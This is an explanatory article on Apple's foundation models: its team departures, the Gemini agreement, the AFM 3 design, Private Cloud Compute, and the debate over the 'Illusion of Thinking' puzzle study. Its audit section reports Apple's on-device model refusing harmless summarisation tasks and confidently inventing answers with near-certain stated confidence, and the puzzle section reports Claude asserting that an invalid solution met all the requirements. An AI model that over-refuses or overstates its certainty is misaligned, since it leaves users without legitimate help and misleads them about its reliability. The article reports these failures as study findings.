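# Apple's Foundation Models team and the debate over "The Illusion of Thinking"

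## Who builds Apple's AI models, and why did Apple turn to Google?

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features that Apple builds into the operating systems of the iPhone, iPad and Mac. It summarises emails and web pages, picks out urgent notifications, translates calls and generates images, and its newest version also runs the voice assistant Siri. The features depend on Apple Foundation Models (AFM), which Apple has produced in three generations, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Apple drew on Google's Gemini models for the third. Apple is also known among AI researchers for a June 2025 paper, "The Illusion of Thinking", which reported that models built to reason fail completely on puzzles past a certain size. A research group at Apple wrote the paper and tested other companies' models.

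A foundation model is a large model that its developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The ones discussed here are mostly language models, which read and write text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. During training the model learns its parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on the device and a server model trained on 13.4 trillion tokens. The server model runs on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for requests too demanding for the device. Apple designed the system so that it doesn't store user data or let Apple see that data.

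A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. The tokens in this working are called thinking tokens. Early examples of reasoning models include OpenAI's o1 and o3, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, and the "thinking" versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

### The model builders and the researchers

John Giannandrea, who had run search and AI at Google, joined Apple in 2018 and became its AI chief. He built the organisation that later produced Apple's foundation models (Smith, 2025, *Meet Amar Subramanya, the 46-year-old Google and Microsoft veteran*). Two more people from Google followed in 2021, in different jobs.

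One was Ruoming Pang, an engineer who had been at Google since 2006. He had led speech-recognition research at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, and co-founded Zanzibar, the system that manages access permissions across Google's services. At Apple he led the development of the foundation models, according to Haranas (2026) in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*. That work included AXLearn, the software framework Apple uses to train its models. Press reports in 2023 described an internal language-model project called Ajax, but Apple showed no such work publicly until 10 June 2024, when it introduced Apple Intelligence at its developer conference. Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) puts Apple's entry into generative AI two years after OpenAI's ChatGPT.

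The other was Samy Bengio, a distinguished scientist who had left Google amid turmoil in its AI research department. Two people familiar with the matter expected him to lead a new AI research unit under Giannandrea, according to Reuters' *Apple hires ex-Google AI scientist who resigned after colleagues' firings* (2021). Unlike Pang, Bengio is one of the six people who wrote *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The first author, Parshin Shojaee, did the work during an internship at Apple. The reasoning models tested on the paper's puzzles came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

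Bengio's and Pang's units were most likely separate groups under Giannandrea, though they may well have talked to each other. In July 2025 Pang's team reported to Daphne Luong, a deputy of Giannandrea, who also ran Apple's research arm. When Apple (2025) announced Giannandrea's retirement that December, it listed Apple Foundation Models and Machine Learning Research as separate parts of his organisation. "The Illusion of Thinking" came from a different team than the one building Apple's models, so it should not be read as the model builders' explanation of why they had no reasoning model to match their rivals'.

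### The Siri that did not arrive

The Siri that Apple presented in June 2024 was supposed to understand a user's personal context, act across apps and respond to what was on the screen. Apple advertised it when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. In March 2025 Apple postponed the personalised features and withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months, according to the news site MacRumors, quoted in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026).

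The same month, Apple moved Siri from Giannandrea to Mike Rockwell, who had helped create the Vision Pro headset. Giannandrea also lost robotics, the Core ML frameworks (Apple's tools for running models inside apps) and other teams close to consumer products. In *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree*, the Bloomberg reporter Gurman (2025) attributes the change to a poor response to Apple Intelligence and repeated delays to Siri. From then on, Rockwell and Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, ran most of the company's AI strategy.

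Buyers sued within weeks. The first complaint in *Landsheft v. Apple*, filed on 19 March 2025 in the federal court for northern California, accused Apple of using features that did not exist to sell phones. The court later consolidated the American consumer cases into this one. Apple answered that it had delayed only two features of a larger suite, personal context and in-app controls. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025) quotes Apple's lawyers as saying that the delay "cannot support" the plaintiffs' "sweeping claims". Apple had a point about the number of features, but it had built much of its advertising around those two.

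In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million. It denies any wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on who was right. Levine (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Settlement*, sets out the terms:

- The settlement covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025.
- Each device earns $25. The sum can rise to $95 if few people claim and can fall below $25 if many do.
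- Claimants must confirm that they expected certain Siri features when they bought the phone and did not receive them.

Judge Noël Wise gave preliminary approval on 17 July 2026, and claims remain open until 21 December. The final hearing is on 24 February 2027. Payments will start at least several months later, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026).

Shareholders have a separate case that is further from resolution. They accuse Apple of fraud for overstating what Siri could do. They also say it misrepresented its compliance with a court order in its App Store dispute with Epic Games, as MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026) explains. Apple moved to dismiss the case on 25 February 2026. The plaintiffs' law firm, KTMC, says the briefing on that motion is complete and mentions no ruling.

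### The departures of 2025

Pang left for Meta in July 2025, when his team had about 100 people. Gurman called his exit the most significant from Apple's AI staff since work on Apple Intelligence began. The first reports put Meta's offer at tens of millions of dollars a year, and Bloomberg later valued the package at more than $200 million over several years. Apple paid engineers doing similar work far less than Meta was offering.

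Money was probably not the only reason Apple's model builders left. Before Pang's departure, Apple's new AI leadership was already exploring whether a model from OpenAI or Anthropic should power the new Siri. Apple was also developing a version that used models from Pang's own group. Gurman, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the talks had hurt morale in the group. Apple's search for an outside model therefore began before they left, and may have helped to drive them away.

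Tom Gunter, a senior deputy to Pang, had left in June. Zhifeng Chen took over the team and put a layer of managers between himself and the engineers, most of whom had reported directly to Pang. Several engineers were telling colleagues they also planned to leave. Bloomberg later reported three more departures from the foundation models team, two to OpenAI and one to Anthropic, and the move of Apple's lead robotics researcher, Jian Zhang, to Meta. The Verge Today's *Four AI researchers are leaving Apple* summarises that report and describes the exits as part of a growing series of departures.

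Pang stayed at Meta for only about seven months. He oversaw AI infrastructure for its Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's next models, until OpenAI recruited him in February 2026 after pursuing him for months. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI hires ex-Apple models head from Meta*, citing the technology news site The Information, which cited an OpenAI spokesperson. In June 2026, Haranas listed him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff who worked on foundation models and had no official title.

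### New leadership and the Google agreement

On 1 December 2025 Apple announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire in the spring. He has since joined CuspAI, a start-up that applies AI to science, according to Apple World Today's *John Giannandrea to retire from Apple next spring*. Amar Subramanya became vice president of AI, a level below Giannandrea's former post, and reports to Federighi. He is in charge of Apple Foundation Models, machine-learning research, and AI Safety and Evaluation. The rest of Giannandrea's organisation went to Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, and Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services.

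Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, ending as head of engineering for the Gemini assistant, and then a few months at Microsoft. Six weeks after his appointment, on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement published on Google's blog (Google, 2026). The next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would help power future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalised Siri due that year. Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute.

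According to the statement, Apple chose Google because, after "careful evaluation", it had found that Google's technology offered "the most capable foundation" for its own models. The two companies did not say which alternatives Apple had evaluated or what it would pay. The stated reason is plausible, since Apple had by then missed its own date for Siri and lost much of its model team's senior staff. But it does not explain why Apple chose Google over OpenAI and Anthropic, the candidates Gurman had named six months earlier.

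Apple's existing ties to Google may have made an agreement easier to reach, though neither company has cited them. Apple had trained its 2025 server model on 8,192 of Google's TPU chips, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, so it already depended on Google's hardware to build its own models. Google and OpenAI had also supplied some of the features that Apple presented in June 2025. Apple's new head of AI had helped to build Google's assistant.

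In June 2026, after presenting the third generation of its models, Apple described the arrangement rather differently. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," Federighi told reporters at a technical briefing, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. He said that Apple used none of the models Google deploys to its own customers and none of the infrastructure it uses to serve them. He also said that Apple's system contained no code from the Gemini app and that Siri did not rely on Google Search for its knowledge of the world.

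Federighi's remark and the January joint statement are mostly about different things, though the remark can sound like a retreat. He was denying that Siri is Google's assistant under an Apple label, whereas the joint statement was about where the models come from. Google adds to the confusion by using "Gemini" for both a series of models and the assistant that runs on them. Lovejoy (2026) draws this distinction in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*.

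Subramanya said that four of the five new models were custom-built for Apple's chips, trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". This is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it is narrower than what many readers would have taken "based on" to mean. That description did not cover the fifth and most capable model, AFM Cloud Pro. He said its quality was similar to that of Gemini's frontier models, which leaves open how much of it came from Google. It runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and Apple treats those machines as an extension of Private Cloud Compute.

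### What has reached users

The delays continued after the agreement. In February 2026, a month after the joint statement, Tsai wrote about a postponement of the Gemini-powered Siri features.

By October the new software was in use. macOS 27 downloads Apple's models to the Mac, and an independent developer released a tool that removes them to free more than 12 gigabytes of storage. Apple had dropped the single switch that turned Apple Intelligence off. On 13 October Apple said that its new assistant, Siri AI, would also come to older Apple TV 4K boxes (second and third generation) in beta with tvOS 27.2, for households that also have an iPhone or iPad with Apple Intelligence. MacRumors reports that Siri AI on the television answers follow-up questions and draws personal context from a paired device. Personal context was one of the two features that Apple had postponed in March 2025.

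## How do Apple's models work, and how does Apple check that they are safe?

The first Apple Foundation Models, from 2024, were a language model with about 3 billion parameters that ran on users' devices and a larger one that ran on Apple's servers. Apple fitted them to particular features, such as summarising notifications or rewriting text, by training a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each one.

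The 2025 generation kept this layout but changed both models. Apple compressed the on-device model to 2 bits per parameter, so each parameter can take only four values. This lets 3 billion parameters fit into about 0.75 gigabytes, compared with 6 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits. Such coarse rounding would normally damage a model seriously, so Apple simulated it during training to let the model adjust, as *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* explains. The server model consists of several smaller networks, called tracks, which run side by side and exchange results only at the start and end of each block of layers, so the chips spend less time waiting for one another. Within each track, every other layer is a mixture of experts, a collection of small sub-networks of which only a few process any given token.

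### The five models of AFM 3

Apple presented the third generation, AFM 3, in June 2026. It has not given parameter counts for the three server models.

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General text and image tasks; 3 billion parameters, all active |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable Apple devices | Siri's new voices, dictation and other tasks; 20 billion parameters, 1 to 4 billion active |
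| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Most server requests; a refined version of the 2025 track design |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Generating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning, and tasks in which the model operates other software |

AFM 3 Core Advanced has the most unusual design. A phone or laptop has a small amount of fast working memory, which all open apps share, and much more flash storage, which is slower. A language model normally has to fit entirely in working memory. A mixture-of-experts model needs less computation but no less memory, because each token may need experts that the previous one didn't, and flash is too slow to load them as fast as the model generates text.

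Apple solved this problem by choosing experts for each prompt instead of each token. The device keeps the full model in flash storage. When a request arrives, a small part of the network processes the prompt and selects a set of experts. The device copies these into working memory and combines them with shared experts that every request uses. Together they form an ordinary small model. Because the shared experts make up much of it, the device has relatively little to copy. The network updates its selection periodically as it writes, so the experts can change if an answer moves from cooking to tax law.

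Apple also sets the number of active parameters in advance for each feature. It tested the new voices and dictation with 1 billion active.

The selection method is called Instruction-Following Pruning, and 9to5Mac (2026) traces it to a study by Apple researchers. Pruning usually means permanently deleting the parameters a model needs least. In Apple's method, a small predictor picks which parameters to use for each instruction, so those left out for one instruction can be used for the next. In the researchers' experiments, a model with 3 billion active parameters beat a conventional model of that size by 5 to 8 points in maths and coding, and rivalled a 9-billion-parameter model.

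The use of flash goes back to *LLM in a Flash*, a paper that Apple researchers released in December 2023. They ran models up to twice the size of the available memory by reading parameters from flash as needed. Three of the researchers, Keivan Alizadeh, Iman Mirzadeh and Mehrdad Farajtabar, later co-wrote "The Illusion of Thinking". The group behind that paper may be separate from the model builders, but its members had worked on problems that mattered to Apple's products.

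Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, measured the model on a MacBook Pro without opening its files. Its 20 billion parameters occupy a 4.95-gigabyte file, or about 2 bits each, and the network reselects its experts roughly every 32 tokens. Two seconds after a long request, the model and its safety filters used 2.0 gigabytes of memory, while an open model of the same class used about 15. On 20 maths problems, Apple's model used about a third as much energy as the best open version Simon ran, but it gave the worst answers of the four models he compared.

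The test was small, with twenty problems run on one laptop, but the result fits Apple's guide for developers, which advises against using the on-device model for basic maths, code and logical reasoning. Apple has made a large model run on about the same resources as a small one, but the model is still not good at reasoning.

### What the models learned from Gemini, and from everyone else

Apple used distillation from Gemini when training four of the five models. The finished models, or students, run without Gemini, their teacher, so requests to them do not pass through it.

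A student model can learn from its teacher model's finished answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which other tokens were likely. Apple had already used this second method in 2025, when it expanded its on-device model into a larger one with 64 experts and used that as the teacher for the last tenth of the small model's training. For AFM 3, Apple has not said which kind of output it took from Gemini, or how much. It has said that all the new models shared "a common initial foundation" before they specialised, but not whether Google helped build that foundation.

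Simon found one clue in the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. AFM 3 Core Advanced uses the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, whereas Apple's 2025 tokenizer had about 150,000 entries. A shared vocabulary makes it much easier for a model to copy a teacher model's probabilities, because both models split text at the same places. But Apple would also have this vocabulary if it had started from a model Google had already trained, so the tokenizer doesn't show how much of AFM 3 is Google's work.

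The rest of the training data comes from the public web, licensed or purchased collections, open datasets, dedicated studies and synthetic text. Apple says it does not train on users' private data or their interactions with its products. Website owners can use robots.txt, a file of instructions for web crawlers, to keep their pages out of training without removing them from Siri and Spotlight search results.

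That opt-out does little to help an author whose book someone else has copied. In September 2025 the novelists Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple in federal court in California, alleging that it had trained its models on pirated books. The neuroscientists Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik filed a similar suit the following month.

### How good are they?

Apple's main evidence comes from side-by-side comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%. The gap was narrower for the on-device models, with AFM 3 Core preferred on 45.6% of prompts and the older model on 23.3%. For questions about images, people preferred the new server model on 37.8% of prompts and the old one on 9.6%, and more than half had no clear winner.

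The new voices scored 4.15 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing system. Overall satisfaction with text answers was roughly 10% higher for AFM 3 Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud, but Apple did not publish the baseline score.

These figures are good evidence that Apple's models improved in a year, but they show little about how the models compare with other developers' models, because the graders worked for Apple and compared them with Apple's own older models. Apple's 2025 evaluation did include outside competitors, and Apple reported that its models matched or beat open models of similar size.

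Apple promised updated benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer". The promise was still on Apple's website on 10 August, and the report does not appear to have come out since. In late October, Simon was relying on the June announcement and had to compile a model card, the standard page of facts about a model, from his own measurements.

### Private Cloud Compute

With most cloud services, users have to trust the operator not to look at their data. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that outsiders could check. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* names five requirements, which in plain words are these:

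- **Stateless computation:** the server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the protections depend on hardware and software, not on staff following a policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** engineers have no special way into a running server, even to repair a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole.
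- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check which software the servers run.

The last requirement depends on attestation, in which each server produces a cryptographic proof of the software it is running. An iPhone sends its request only if Apple has approved that software. Apple publishes the compiled programs, so researchers can look for anything that would store or leak data. It also provides research tools, and for the Google servers it has promised access to live machines in a special research mode through its bug-bounty programme.

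Until June 2026 the whole system ran on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, so Apple now has to protect its users' data from the company that operates the machines. The basic tool is confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory while the program runs so that the machine's owner can't read it. Intel processors, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip each supply part of this protection.

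Apple uses other protections alongside encryption because attackers can sometimes infer secrets from side effects such as timing. It keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered one. Apple requires proof from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. It holds the encryption keys in a separate virtual machine that takes no outside input. Google Cloud says the two companies jointly developed the host machines' software and made it open source.

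When it announced the models, Apple wrote that the Google servers maintained "the same guarantees" as its own. Its security engineers wrote more cautiously that the servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, so the protections were incomplete at launch. Apple postponed the updated security guide and the details of its research programme until later in the year. The companies have also not disclosed which Google Cloud regions they use, according to InfoQ (2026). The design looks strong, but early users had to take more of it on trust than they did with Apple's own servers, which remain in use alongside Google's.

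### Safety rules and a failure in public

Private Cloud Compute protects the data people send to a model, but it doesn't ensure the quality or safety of the model's responses. Apple has four Responsible AI principles for that: give users tools that meet specific needs, represent people around the world without stereotypes, look for possible misuse and harm at every stage of design, and protect privacy.

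Apple puts its general principles into practice with a safety taxonomy, which classifies sensitive content that its models should handle with care. It trains the models to do so in several languages and adds guardrail models that screen for harmful content. Native speakers help its red teams, people who deliberately try to provoke bad answers, refine their tests. On the Mac, Simon found two guardrail models with 300 million parameters each, one of them for images. They run separately from the main model, so Apple can update them without retraining it.

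In 2024, Apple reported that human graders judged roughly 6 to 8% of its models' answers to hostile prompts to be harmful. For AFM 3, it reports "significant progress" but gives no rate.

In July 2024 Apple also signed the Biden White House's voluntary AI commitments, which 15 other companies had already signed. The commitments included testing systems before release and reporting publicly on their capabilities and limits. They had no legal force, and the Biden administration left office six months later. Apple's missing technical report and model card suggest that it is not taking the commitment to public reporting very seriously.

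Laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. These frameworks specify which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Apple does not appear to have published one. It was not among the 16 companies that promised such frameworks at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and it mentions no tests for dangers of this kind in its AFM 3 announcement. This is harder to excuse for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which can operate other software and which Apple compares with Gemini's best models, than for a small model that writes summaries.

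Apple's most embarrassing failure was far more ordinary. In December 2024, an iPhone summary of BBC News alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The headline appeared under the BBC's name, and the BBC complained. Other errors followed, including a summary that named the winner of the world darts championship before the final was played.

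Apple first promised to make it clearer when text was a summary. In January 2025 it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining ones in italics. News summaries returned later that year with iOS 26 as an option, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning. These changes affected how the phone presented summaries, and readers still had to check them for accuracy.

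### An independent audit

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) also tested how Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, handled summaries, among other tasks. The researchers used the version that outside developers can build into their apps, without the private adapters that Apple uses for its own features. They did not record the software version, but the paper dates from August 2026, so they probably tested the 2025 model.

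Apple's model wrote the best summaries of the four small models in the comparison. Another AI model judged 86.2% of them faithful to the source. But Apple's model also refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts, while the others refused none. Switching on Apple's more permissive guardrail setting made almost no difference.

The results were much worse when a question rested on a false premise, for example by asking about something that does not exist. Apple's model confidently made up an answer to 69.1% of 110 such questions, compared with 26.4% for Google's Gemma, 12.7% for Meta's Llama and 7.3% for Ministral, from the French company Mistral. Apple's model declined or challenged fewer than a third of these questions, even though its guardrails were too strict with harmless texts.

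Users would have had little chance of noticing. When asked how sure it was, the model gave a figure near 99% almost regardless of whether it was right. Pandey and colleagues then trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could see, such as an answer's length and its hedging words. Given a correct answer and a wrong one, both stated with high confidence, the classifier would rank the correct one higher about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

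Apple could fairly object to part of this test, since its 2025 report warns developers that the on-device model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". But the people who use those developers' apps don't see that warning.

The researchers also tried asking the model the same question five times and withholding the answer if the replies disagreed, a remedy that any developer could add. On 76 questions with false premises, the share of confidently invented answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. On ordinary factual questions, the accuracy of the remaining answers rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. But the method required about five times as much computation, and the app answered only 28.2% of the factual questions.

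## What did "The Illusion of Thinking" test, and which results survived checking?

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested whether reasoning models apply general methods or mostly match patterns from their training data. It followed GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study of the same question in language models, and four of its six authors had worked on both. GSM-Symbolic found that models scored worse on school maths problems when the researchers changed only the numbers, and up to 65% worse when they added an irrelevant remark.

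Researchers usually measure reasoning with mathematics benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Shojaee and colleagues started with these benchmarks and found the results hard to interpret. They gave reasoning models and ordinary ones the same total number of tokens, which let the ordinary models make more attempts at each problem. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models did better on AIME, a contest for strong American school students, and their lead was larger on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones.

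Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the newer problems were, if anything, easier. Greater difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain why thinking helped more on them. The models did worse on the newer problems, perhaps because their training data contained the older problems and their answers, which researchers call contamination.

Puzzles avoid some of these difficulties. A researcher can enlarge a puzzle one piece at a time without changing its rules, and a program can check every move, including those a model tries while reasoning. Contamination is less of a concern but still possible, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the researchers later acknowledged that methods for solving their puzzles "likely exist in models' training data".

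### The four puzzles and the set-up

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1, so 31 for five disks and 255 for eight |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space; a checker can only slide forward or jump over one of the other colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1, so 24 for four of each colour |
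| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there | Roughly proportional to N; 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into a single stack in a set order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to N |

The number of moves required grows fastest in Tower of Hanoi. A player has to move all the smaller disks to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them all again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. In River Crossing, the boat held two people when there were two or three pairs. It held three when there were more pairs, and this choice later caused problems.

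The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. They chose these models because users can read their reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show its models' reasoning, so the researchers used o3-mini mainly to measure accuracy.

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A model had to list every move, and a simulator then carried out the list. In Tower of Hanoi, a solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure, even if the other 254 moves were correct.

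### What the models did

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest. Thinking therefore raised the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed to about zero, but did not prevent the collapse.

Claude with thinking solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles but none with nine disks. Zero successes in 25 attempts rules out a true success rate above about 11% at 95% confidence, so small samples alone don't explain the collapse.

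On the other puzzles, the models failed at much shorter solution lengths. They failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, and at River Crossing mostly with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suspected that the models had little to learn from because the web contains few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs.

In one published example, Claude struggled with only two pairs. It rejected legal moves because it mixed up which bank an agent was on. It then settled on a sequence whose third crossing leaves an actor with the wrong agent, and wrote that it met all the requirements.

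The researchers also counted thinking tokens. The models used more of them as the puzzles grew, but began using fewer shortly before their accuracy collapsed, although they were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues called this "counterintuitive" and took it as a sign that reasoning models cannot simply think longer about harder problems. The token counts alone don't show why the models stopped early.

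The researchers extracted every solution Claude wrote in its working and ran each one through the simulator. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones, a pattern known as overthinking. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it found the correct solution late, after trying wrong ones. On puzzles beyond the point where its accuracy collapsed, it found no correct solution.

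In the published example of overthinking, Claude solved a two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves and then went through the same solution six more times. But it kept returning to what looked like a typo in the description of the goal, so a badly formatted prompt may have caused some of the repetition.

### A joke that went viral

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), dated 10 June, argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. Its first author, "C. Opus", is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which did most of the writing. The second, Alex Lawsen, worked on AI governance at the American funder Open Philanthropy. RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* first presented the reply as Anthropic's own and later corrected the mistake.

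Lawsen then explained that he had intended the comment as "obvious satire" and that it was full of errors. He called its spread "kind of scary", according to The Decoder. In the part of his account that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen says a researcher told him that people regularly submit work of about this quality to conferences.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thought Apple's paper "basically correct". In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he complained that people were still circulating the comment as a serious refutation, and he likened the affair to the Sokal hoax, in which a physicist placed a nonsense article in a cultural studies journal.

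Lawsen's intentions don't affect whether the objections are valid, however, and Apple's researchers revised their paper to address the two main ones. The November 2025 version drops the largest sizes of two puzzles and adds a reply to critics. It also reports new experiments, including one that removed the randomness from R1's output and one that gave models the algorithm for Checker Jumping. An earlier revision, from July, may already have contained these changes.

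The revised version keeps all the main findings, but its abstract is a little milder. In June, Shojaee and colleagues wrote of "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities", and they dropped "crucial" and "true" in the revision.

### River crossings that nobody can make

The June version included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These have no solution, as Opus and Lawsen pointed out, so a model scored zero even if it recognised that the task was impossible.

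This is because the rule about agents allows only two kinds of arrangement. Either all the agents are on one bank and the actors can be anywhere, or there are agents on both banks and every actor is with their own agent. A solution has to move all the agents across using only these arrangements.

With five pairs and a boat for three, this is just possible:

1. The actors shuttle across until three of them are on the far bank and the boat is back on the near one.
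2. Their three agents cross together, which makes three complete pairs on the far bank.
3. One pair brings the boat back, so three pairs are now on the near bank.
4. The three agents on the near bank cross together, which puts all five on the far bank.
5. The actors fetch those who are still waiting.

The solution takes 11 crossings. With six pairs, four agents would be waiting at the fourth step, but the boat holds only three. The travellers could then only send one complete pair over and bring one back, so they would never get any further.

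Apple's researchers removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They said that these needed a boat for four, which changed the structure of the problem, but did not say that the puzzles were impossible. They added that their conclusion didn't depend on those sizes, because most of the models already failed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle. This is a good defence of what they measured, but it leaves open whether other reasoning models would have failed too.

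Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on River Crossing in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used only puzzles that have a solution and ran each setting 10 times. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two people, which is enough to get at most three pairs across. Apple's claim about River Crossing therefore seems to hold for the models Apple tested, but not for every reasoning model available in 2025.

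Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This version is much easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and take the other pairs across one at a time. That takes 99 trips over and 98 back, or 197 crossings, and every actor stays with their agent throughout. The solver only needs to find the pattern once and repeat it without losing count.

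Gemini did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, and worst with five. In these cases the solver can't just repeat a pattern. With five pairs, three agents have to cross together at the right moment, one pair has to return, and the remaining three agents have to fill the next boat. The solver can choose who goes, but there is no other way through the middle of the puzzle. Four pairs allow slightly more freedom.

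Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the difficulty, that there are few valid solutions. They wrongly added that puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat have a wider range of solutions, when by their own rule those puzzles have none. They also overstated their case by attributing Apple's poor River Crossing results to impossible puzzles, because the models Apple tested had failed on solvable ones too.

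### Did the models run out of room?

The second objection was that the number of moves in a Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles with each added disk, so at some size the full list exceeds the token limit. A model that stops there may still be able to work out the remaining moves. Opus and Lawsen cited an output in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short.

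In the first version of their comment, Opus and Lawsen mistakenly calculated that the largest puzzle that would fit within the token limit had seven or eight disks. Apple had observed the collapse at that size, so the limit would have explained the whole result. They had assumed that a model had to write out the full sequence of moves again at every step, which would make the number of tokens grow with the square of the number of moves, but Apple had asked for a single list in the final answer. In the corrected version, they put the limit at 12 to 13 disks and noted that the collapse comes earlier.

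A limit of 12 to 13 disks corresponds to about ten tokens a move. At that rate, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,600 of the 64,000 tokens available, and a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000. Apple also instructed models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution in their reasoning, so a model that wrote a 12-disk solution once there and again in its answer would exceed the token limit.

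Apple's researchers removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. By this estimate, the 12-disk result is still doubtful, but the collapse at eight or nine disks is not. They also showed that the models made mistakes long before reaching the token limit. The ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, and the first illegal move typically came within about the first 100. A token limit can explain why a list of moves is cut short, but it doesn't directly explain such early errors.

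The Spanish team tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini to solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so no single answer came close to the token limit. Gemini still failed consistently from around eight disks, as the models Apple tested had.

The staged experiment also supported Apple's finding about thinking tokens. Gemini used more tokens per request as the puzzles grew, then fewer once they became too hard for it to solve. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues looked at the average per request rather than the total because a run that fails at the first stage uses few tokens overall, however hard the puzzle is.

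In a second version of the experiment, two copies of Gemini took turns, each continuing from the other's moves. They did worse than one copy working alone and struggled with as few as four disks. They usually made no illegal moves, but they moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal and kept using many tokens on puzzles they never solved.

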